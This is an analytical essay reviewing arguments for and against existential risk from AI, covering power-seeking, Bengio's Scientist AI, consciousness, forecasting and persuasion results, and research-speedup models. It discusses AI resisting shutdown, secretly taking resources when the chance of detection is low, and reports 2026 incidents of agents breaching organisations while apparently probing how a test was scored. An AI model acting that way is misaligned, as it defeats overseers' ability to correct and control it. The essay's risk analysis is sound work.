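The philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on agentic planning and strategic awareness, two abilities that could make an advanced agent dangerous. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his definition of agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith says a planner has strategic awareness if its models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. For example, it could predict the result of resisting shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and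 would use that knowledge when making its plans.

A self-driving car plans well, but its models cover only roads and traffic, not the company that could switch it off, so it has a lot of agency but no strategic awareness. Neither definition requires feelings or human-like beliefs. Carlsmith includes systems that come close enough to planning "to make no predictive difference", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include a robot that crosses a room without human-like beliefs about the room.

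An agent might not need intelligence either. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that ChatGPT doesn't think, reason or understand, yet acts successfully and gets better with training. A sea wave also changes the world, but it can't learn to do so more successfully. "We have liberated agency from intelligence," Floridi writes. As evidence that ChatGPT understood nothing, he asked it for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it failed to answer "Laura."

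Carrigan's *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023) objects that such a system doesn't improve by itself, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. This accurately describes how companies develop these systems, but a finished system can still take many steps without anyone directing each one.

Floridi's conclusion also depends on treating intelligence as understanding. If intelligence is defined more broadly to include learning and reaching goals, a system that learns to give better answers to many kinds of question has some intelligence. A silly mistake in early 2023 shows only that its intelligence was limited. Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital is a better example of action without intelligence. In August 2012, it flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $400 million.

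### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition when they say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would try to gain power. In a passage quoted by Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He attributes the despots in human history to the way natural selection shaped the brains of "a certain species of primate", as quoted in the introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, similarly argues that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting impulse to dominate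 others.

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro can agree with Pinker that an intelligent system might have almost any goal. They argue that power is useful for most goals, so an AI could seek it without any love of power. Suppose a charity tells an AI to deliver as many mosquito nets as possible over ten years. If someone switches the AI off in the second year, it will deliver fewer nets, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. More money and computers would also help it deliver nets. Bengio and colleagues call staying on and gaining resources instrumental goals, because the AI would pursue them only as a means to something else.

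The argument needs five premises:

1. The system pursues a goal that extends into the future.
2. Staying switched on, or having more resources, would help it reach the goal.
3. It can work this out, which takes something like Carlsmith's strategic awareness.
4. It has a way of getting those things that is worth the cost and the risk.
5. Nothing else in its goals or training outweighs the advantage.

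Pinker's point about despots doesn't contradict any of these, as commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained. Bengio and colleagues note that humans are driving many species extinct without intending to, so an AI could do great harm without wanting to dominate anyone.

A system that learns by imitating human writing might also imitate the self-preservation that evolved in humans, even though Zador and LeCun are right that AI itself didn't evolve. Bengio and colleagues add that some developers may deliberately give an AI a wish to survive, perhaps to make it seem more human.

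Better objections dispute particular premises. Many AI systems finish a task and stop, so the first premise is false for them. The second holds for most ambitious goals, but an AI told to book one train ticket gains almost nothing from a second data centre. And an AI that does need more resources could often get them honestly, as the one buying mosquito nets could by applying for a grant.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose an AI has a chance *p* of reaching its goal with the resources people gave it, and a higher chance *q* if it secretly takes more. There is also a chance *d* that people notice and shut it down, in which case it fails. Taking more improves its chances only if

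(1 − *d*)*q* > *p*

If a task is easy and *p* is already 95 per cent, even resources that guarantee success are worth taking only if the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent. If a task is very hard and extra resources would raise the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent, they are worth taking if the chance of being caught is below 80 per cent. So the incentive to take resources is strongest for an AI with a hard goal and weak supervision. It also grows as the AI gets better at avoiding detection, which is why Bengio and colleagues expect any bargain with a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI could win a conflict.

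The fifth premise depends on training. Developers could try to teach an AI never to resist shutdown or break the law, whatever its task. Bengio and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. People may specify a goal badly, as the charity would if it counted nets delivered but cared about nets in use. An AI may also learn a slightly different goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour later.

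The argument makes a good case that many capable agents would have some reason to seek power. It doesn't establish that most would act on that reason, still less that they would succeed, because having a reason to seek power doesn't give an agent the means to get it.

### Understanding without agency

Bengio and colleagues would rather build an AI that understands the world without pursuing goals in it. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to be a dangerous agent. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

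It would have two parts. A world model would produce possible explanations of the data and estimate how likely each one is. An inference machine would use those explanations to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true. A researcher could ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, get a number, and ask for the reasoning behind it.

A chess program is goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense because it prefers winning to losing. A forecaster doesn't need such a preference. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days like today, and trainers score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The forecaster gets the best average score by forecasting a 70 per cent chance of rain. If the trainers gave rainy days double weight, it would do best by forecasting about 82 per cent, which is biased towards rain. Bengio and colleagues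 want training that never introduces such a bias, so that every question has one correct probability given the system's model of the world. The system would then have no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on people.

Forecasts can still change what they predict, as when a poll discourages one candidate's supporters from voting. To prevent the AI from exploiting this, the proposal is to have it predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

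The proposal was a research plan in February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the ideal. But even a perfect version could change the world a great deal. They want scientists to use it to speed up research, including medical research. They also want other developers to use it as a guard that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A malicious user could also ask it how to build a weapon.

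It can also be hard to keep a system from becoming part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask a non-agentic system what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. The user and the system would together form an agent, like the government and its adviser on power cuts.

Companies have a strong incentive to build such combinations. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a day and an employee needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes more than 83 hours, so the company has to hire about ten people, ignore most of the advice or let the AI act on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the same trade-off, in which autonomy saves human effort by reducing oversight. They also report that Salesforce, a business software company, aimed to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025.

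Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies, and between countries, to favour AI systems that are more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. Nobody can know that figure with any confidence, but companies can see without it that customers will pay more for a finished job than for advice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the damage from mistakes to discourage companies from giving AI systems more autonomy. Both pressures are real, and they probably lead companies to hand over control first where mistakes do little damage.

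### Whether a machine has to wake up

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen argues that becoming conscious would not in itself make an AI more dangerous. If someone made an existing AI conscious and left its intelligence unchanged, it would have experiences but could do only what it could do before. In many stories, a machine becomes dangerous at the moment it becomes conscious, an idea VanRullen attributes to confusing consciousness with intelligence. He quotes a similar example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If you analyse a program and find that it will destroy humanity, learning that it will also be conscious shouldn't change your prediction.

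VanRullen's diagram of existential risk has one axis for intelligence and another for consciousness, and the risk rises only with intelligence. The diagram leaves out agency and the means to act, although his definition of existential risk requires the AI to have both a harmful objective and the capability to carry it out. A highly intelligent system would therefore fall in the most dangerous part of the diagram even if it had no goals and no connection to the outside world.

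Real incidents also suggest that agency matters more than consciousness. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored, which fits an instrumental goal better than a desire for power. The break-ins were real whether or not any of these systems was conscious, which nobody has shown.

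Researchers disagree about whether AI could be conscious at all. VanRullen doubts that today's language models are conscious, because they learn a word like "chocolate" mainly from other words, whereas people also connect it with a taste and a smell. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts AI consciousness more generally. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he says that intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness is mostly about being, and that people expect them to go together because they do in humans. Seth says that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works rather like a language model, but it doesn't talk, and nobody seems to think it is conscious.

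Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. Unlike a computer, a brain has no software that can be separated from its hardware, and some neurons apparently fire to clear away their own metabolic waste. He adds that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so a simulated brain might not feel anything. He admits that this is a minority view and that he could be wrong.

Others are much more open to the idea of conscious AI. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent, and that in 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said it already existed. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) describes an experiment in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other and discussed consciousness in every conversation. This is weak evidence,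 because the model learned from human writing, which often discusses consciousness.

Whether AI would reshape the world hardly depends on who is right about machine consciousness. A simulated rainstorm leaves the floor dry, but a simulated accountant could still produce correct accounts. If Seth's argument works, it rules out feelings in today's kind of computer, but not any particular ability.

Consciousness could still matter indirectly. VanRullen considers the possibility that some advanced abilities require it, perhaps because the brain uses consciousness for general reasoning. Companies that wanted those abilities would then have to build conscious systems, whether or not they meant to. Nobody has identified an ability that definitely requires consciousness. He also mentions the more hopeful idea that a conscious AI would feel empathy and avoid hurting people, though humans are conscious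 and capable of empathy and have still fought many wars.

AI consciousness is most likely to affect the world through people's beliefs about it. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Google dismissed him for breaching confidentiality. Other people may conclude the same about more convincing systems. Seth compares the impression to an optical illusion in which two equal lines look different even after you have measured them. People might similarly know that an AI feels nothing and still be unable to stop perceiving feelings in it.

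The belief that an AI is conscious could give it power without making it more capable. Users might help it out of sympathy, even if its arguments were weak, and VanRullen warns that some could harm themselves or others for the sake of its supposed interests. Seth worries that people will grant AI systems rights that make them harder to control or shut down. Wrongly denying that an AI is conscious also has risks, because the AI could suffer, and VanRullen suggests that mistreatment might turn a harmless system against people. These risks would leave a company with a difficult choice if one of its systems started behaving dangerously while thousands of customers begged the company not to switch it off.

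## How far a mind can outperform people at real tasks

Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument depends on an AI being far better than the best people at tasks that bring money, influence or new technology. Chess programs are that much better at chess, but not every task allows such a large advantage. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) explain that a task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

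### Chollet's ball

In March 2026, Chollet argued in a series of tweets that intelligence has an upper limit, and that people are wrong to picture it as something like height, which could increase forever. He called intelligence a "conversion ratio", in line with his earlier definition of it as efficiency at gaining skill. Because such a ratio has a best possible value, he compared raising intelligence with "making the ball rounder", which changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. Chollet accepts that machines will be faster than people and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

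Nobody has calculated how efficient learning can get, so nobody knows how close people already are to the limit. Even an AI that learned no more efficiently than a person could learn more in total, because it could have vastly more experience to learn from.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who quotes the tweets on his blog Noahpinion, raised a similar possibility a year earlier. He says that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but sounds like any fairly smart person when he talks about where to get lunch. Smith suspects that thoughtful people are already close to the limit for that sort of judgement. He may be right, but choosing where to get lunch may also be too easy a problem for greater intelligence to help much, as with noughts and crosses.

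The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, thinks the limit comes from the world rather than the mind. People know only scattered facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In mathematics, coding and most office work, the gaps follow regular patterns and someone can check the answer, so a better reasoner can do extremely well. Smith's example is an AI that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. But Sosin thinks most of what matters depends on complex systems, where the known facts aren't enough to fill the gaps. A better reasoner would need new facts there, and reasoning alone doesn't produce them.

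### Irreducible error

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people are already close to the "irreducible error" in forecasting and persuasion, the error that remains however good the reasoner is. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

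A common way of scoring forecasts shows what irreducible error means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability *p*, given everything anyone could know at the time, and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

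Better forecasting can shrink only the first part. Suppose a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.25, and a perfect forecaster will average 0.24, which is only slightly better. There is more room for improvement when *p* is 95 per cent. A forecaster who says 80 per cent will average 0.07, and about a third of that is avoidable.

But *p* depends on the available information. A tossed coin is a fifty-fifty bet for a bystander, but perhaps not for a robot filming the toss with a high-speed camera. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, writing that irreducible error isn't a fixed number and that better polling leads to better forecasts. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of calculation, so a trained team with simple tools can get nearly as much out of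 the data as anyone could.

The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting accuracy, so it would be surprising if they had reached its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were talking about trained people with modern tools, not about human biology. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that only a contest can settle the question. It also matters that they specified *simple* tools, because a human team that could consult the best AI could always avoid losing by copying its answers.

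### How chaos limits prediction

Some irreducible error comes from chaos, the exponential growth of small errors behind Amodei's limit of intrinsic complexity. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every day, it reaches *e* × 2ᵗ after *t* days. A forecast stops being useful when the error grows to some size *E*, which happens after

log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. This is why a thousandfold better measurement adds only log₂(1,000) days, or about ten. Even a millionfold improvement adds only about twenty. Each extra day of forecast requires measurements twice as good as the day before.

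Heninger and Johnson use the weather as their main example. Simulations forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical average for the place and date. Pinball becomes unpredictable sooner. According to AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disc. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million, to the size of the discs.

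Chaotic systems can have predictable averages even when individual events are unpredictable. For example, anyone with the weather records can estimate how many wet days Manchester will have next year, but not whether it will rain on a particular day. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding such patterns, though Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

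They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because a manipulator couldn't always predict their reactions. This might protect a particular person from precise, long-term control, but it would do less to protect a population, since an advertiser can sell a lot of soap without knowing who will buy it.

### Control without long-range prediction

A person can sometimes control a system without being able to predict it far ahead. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that chaos limits any player's skill, but also acknowledges that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. In the essay's forum discussion, one reader quotes a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop because of fatigue.

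Frequent correction works because it gives errors little time to grow. If an error doubles every day but someone reduces it to one millimetre each morning, it never exceeds two millimetres. A commenter in the same discussion cites fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The commenter says that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another.

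A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on forecasts that chaos makes impossible. A government that can't predict next year's hurricanes can still stop subsidising insurance for houses on the beach. Human rivals face the same chaos, so an AI could fail to predict next month's weather and still outdo them all. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* similarly argues that chaos sets real limits but wouldn't stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity.

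These replies show that a limit on prediction doesn't necessarily limit power. But a controller must be able to see what is happening and intervene in time. To steer an economy with daily corrections, an AI would first need control of interest rates or taxes.

### The forecasting prediction

The best human forecasters are much better than ordinary ones, so ordinary people, at least, are some way from the limit of forecasting accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

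AI has recently caught up with the best people on some tests. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and on questions generated automatically from sources such as economic databases. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But its overall result had a p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence that its accuracy differs from the superforecasters'. The institute said the results suggested parity more than outperformance.

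Even parity with superforecasters is uncertain, because they last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of later questions, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark still compares newer AI systems with the 2024 human forecasts. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

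The market questions have another complication, which is that forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard did better than repeating that price. Among those with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse, and none reliably did better. The prices may already have been about as accurate as forecasts can be, or they may have contained errors that nobody on the leaderboard had yet found.

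On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. AIs also finished second and fifth, with humans third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. A Texan named Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The result shows that a cheap AI can beat a large field of people, but the field didn't necessarily include the world's best forecasters, and the people competed as individuals rather than as a team.

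A contest between teams comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a match that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals individually beat every bot. But the professionals' lead had already shrunk from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026.

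The forecasting prediction, as worded, still holds, because AI has matched trained humans but hasn't meaningfully outperformed a team of them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already false or soon to be, which goes further than these results support. Still, we would see parity whether both teams were near the limit or the bots were about to overtake. The next few seasons will give better evidence, since the bots' scores should level off if people are near the limit. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would instead pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

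One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, that human slowness matters in chess but is irrelevant in most areas, already looks doubtful. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says that speed is AI's main advantage, because it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one tournament question, Preseen's AI read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. A human team could also do that, but not for every question.

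These tests also leave out the forecasts a planner needs most, which are about what would happen if someone took a certain action. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to Alexander in 2026 thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters. The Metaculus Cup also covers only four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

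### The persuasion prediction

AI has a clearer lead in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

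The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
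| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching cut AI's lead, measured within each study, from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

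The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

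This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because expert humans were about as persuasive per message as AI. But it counts against their view that speed rarely matters. The rules may have exaggerated AI's advantage somewhat, since human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

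Neither result tests the prediction about persuasion as worded. Agreeing with a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, and people often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. No one has yet run a proper test, which would ask AI and skilled human persuaders to talk people into something they had good reason to refuse, such as handing a stranger money they had been told to keep. Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that people are already near the limit in persuasion looks wrong, at least for text conversations with strangers.

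A lead of a few points also doesn't let AI control what people think. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

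### Large effects without a much better mind

A limit on how well one mind can reason doesn't limit how much many machines can do. Smith thinks daily life has changed little so far, but gives three reasons why AI could raise productivity enormously even if it never becomes much smarter than people.

The simplest is replication. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, but people can add artificial ones by building data centres, and robots could extend this to physical work. Replication could make forecasting much cheaper, for instance. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 each, a ministry could buy 2,000 forecasts for the price of one from people, and could check decisions that wouldn't justify a $10,000 forecast. But more copies don't necessarily make any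 single forecast better. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did.

Smith also suggests that AI could gather knowledge that an organisation has but nobody in it could write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. The mirrors are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. Smith says that even Zeiss's staff don't fully know how they do it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among them. He imagines a refinery that records its workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, so that an AI can combine what they all do and suggest improvements. Lagging firms could then catch up much faster. This is plausible, but Smith doesn't name a factory that has done it. The workers would have to agree to the recording, and the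 firm would still have to try each suggestion on a real production line.

Smith also thinks AI might exploit regularities too complicated for people to grasp, which he calls "cloud laws". Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to use it fluently, though nobody can fully explain how. Smith suggests that economies, politics or turbulent air might have similar regularities. If so, teams of people with ordinary tools couldn't catch up with AI, because each person can grasp only simple patterns and has to explain them to the others.

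Language is a good example, but it may be an unusually easy case. Developers could train models on trillions of words, whereas Americans have held only about sixty presidential elections. An AI might need far more examples than that to find a complicated law of politics, and if politics is chaotic enough, there may be no such law.

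## How far thinking can replace experiment and physical work

If an AI could work out the result of an experiment without running it, the slow laboratories that Kelly describes would hardly matter. Yudkowsky comes close to claiming this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average person would have an IQ of 140 by our standards. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, one per second, and people realise that the pattern is binary code. The first 4,194,304 bits form a single picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later.

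Physicists spend the years between pictures developing theories of how the aliens' universe works. By the third picture they have a fairly good theory, and the later pictures look much as they expect. Eventually people learn to manipulate the aliens who sent the message, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and order the local equivalent of proteins by mail. The takeover takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

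Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein learned only a small fraction of what he could have from his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still have preferred Newton's theory. He accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn, since one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But at that rate twenty bits could single out one theory among a million, and a webcam frame can contain millions of bits.

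Most of those bits don't help anyone choose between theories of gravity. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that far too many theories fit a falling apple. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert the same pull on everything. Newton's idea that all masses attract each other would look doubtful, because two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and start half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a slight draught would move them more. After twenty frames of the same fall, another frame adds almost nothing.

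To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from centuries of observations of Mercury and from photographs of starlight during a solar eclipse. titotal tricked readers by asking them to deduce the laws of physics from pictures of an apple and some grass. Both pictures were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

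This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's literal claim, which is only that the AI would think of general relativity. But an AI can't do much with a theory that is one of thousands on a list. To shorten the list, it needs observations for which the theories make different predictions. A better reasoner could choose those observations more cleverly and need fewer of them, but it would still need some.

### Calculating instead of experimenting

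In practice, an AI could look up general relativity in a textbook. It might then try to simulate an experiment from the known laws of physics, but an exact simulation is usually hopeless. To describe 28 electrons exactly, even on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, a computer would have to store about 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

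Physicists use approximations instead. With one popular method, simulating ten times as many electrons takes about a thousand times as long, and the simplest versions can get a basic property of a crystal wrong by a factor of two. With a more accurate method, simulating ten times as many electrons takes about ten thousand times as long. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues more generally that predicting some systems takes at least as much work as running them step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility and thinks it would limit any AI too.

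These arguments apply to complete simulations, but there may be a shortcut to the answer to a particular question. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating every atom as the protein folds, because it learned from shapes that experimenters had already measured. A rough calculation can also help a laboratory decide what to test. If it correctly rules out 990 of 1,000 candidate materials, the laboratory has to make only ten.

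### How much faster research could get

Most research therefore mixes tasks that thinking can speed up with tasks that it can't. Jones built his 2025 model to estimate how much faster the whole would go. It treats research as a large set of tasks, and three things determine how much AI helps:

- the share of the tasks that machines do
- how good the machines are at those tasks
- how strongly the weakest tasks limit the whole

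"Machines" here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. People can do every task, but a laboratory uses a machine wherever that is cheaper.

How much the weakest tasks limit overall progress depends on the kind of average used to combine the tasks' outputs. Suppose two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and one improves without limit. Under an ordinary average, progress also rises without limit, but under a harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to the lowest values, it can never more than double. Jones uses the harmonic mean for his main examples.

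The harmonic mean can be pictured as a project whose tasks happen one after another, so its total time is the sum of the task times. According to official figures, pay is about two thirds of research spending. If people's tasks take up two thirds of the budget, then in the model they also take up two thirds of the time.

If machines become infinitely good at their present tasks, those tasks take no time, and the project takes two thirds as long as before. The tasks also cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people, 1.5 times what it spent on them before. This cuts the remaining time by a third. The project now takes 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, of its original time, so progress is 2.25 times as fast.

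AI could also take over some of the tasks that people do now. If ρ is the share of those tasks left to people, their part of the project shrinks from 2/3 to ρ × 2/3. The same two savings then give a maximum speedup of

(ρ × 2/3)⁻²

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | ρ | ρ × 2/3 | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Half | 0.5 | 1/3 | 9 times |
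| Nine tenths | 0.1 | 1/15 | 225 times |

For a tenfold speedup, Jones's threshold for transformative AI, ρ × 2/3 has to equal 1/√10, or about 0.32. That makes ρ about 0.47, so AI has to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do and be infinitely productive at those tasks. The required productivity falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If machines do half of all research tasks today, they need to become about 100 times as productive when AI takes over 60 per cent of the human tasks, and about 10 times as productive when it takes over 80 per cent.

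Amodei's country of geniuses would therefore fall short of the threshold if more than about half of researchers' work couldn't happen inside a computer. He also expects the geniuses to direct robots and human assistants, but in this model the assistants' work still counts as human work.

These maximums are generous, because the third of the budget assigned to machines also pays for telescopes, buildings and electricity. If AI does only half of the machines' work, even infinitely good AI would make progress only 1.44 times as fast. The effect would be very large over a long enough period, though not rapid. If annual productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

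### Weak points in the model

The estimate of how strongly tasks limit each other comes from a study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of human teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In the typical field, a team's results were close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual results. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds when a machine becomes a thousand times better at one task.

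The results depend heavily on the estimated exponent in the formula. If the limits were weaker and the exponent were −3 instead of −2, AI would need to take over only about 30 per cent of human tasks to make a tenfold speedup possible. If the slowest task alone determined the overall speed, the exponent would be −1 and the required share would be 85 per cent.

Jones, an economist, also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate. This is a good reason to expect bottlenecks when a machine masters one task, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could take over many tasks at once.

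The speedups are also immediate effects, calculated for a fixed budget. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, the long-run gain will be smaller. But a company whose research became four times as productive might spend more on it, and in the model, doubling the budget initially doubles the rate of progress.

The list of tasks is also fixed, although researchers can often reach the same result another way. AlphaFold, for example, turned a laboratory task into a computing task. New tools can also create work for people. Jones cites economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers enormously improved parts of particle physics, but that people still do a large share of the important tasks.

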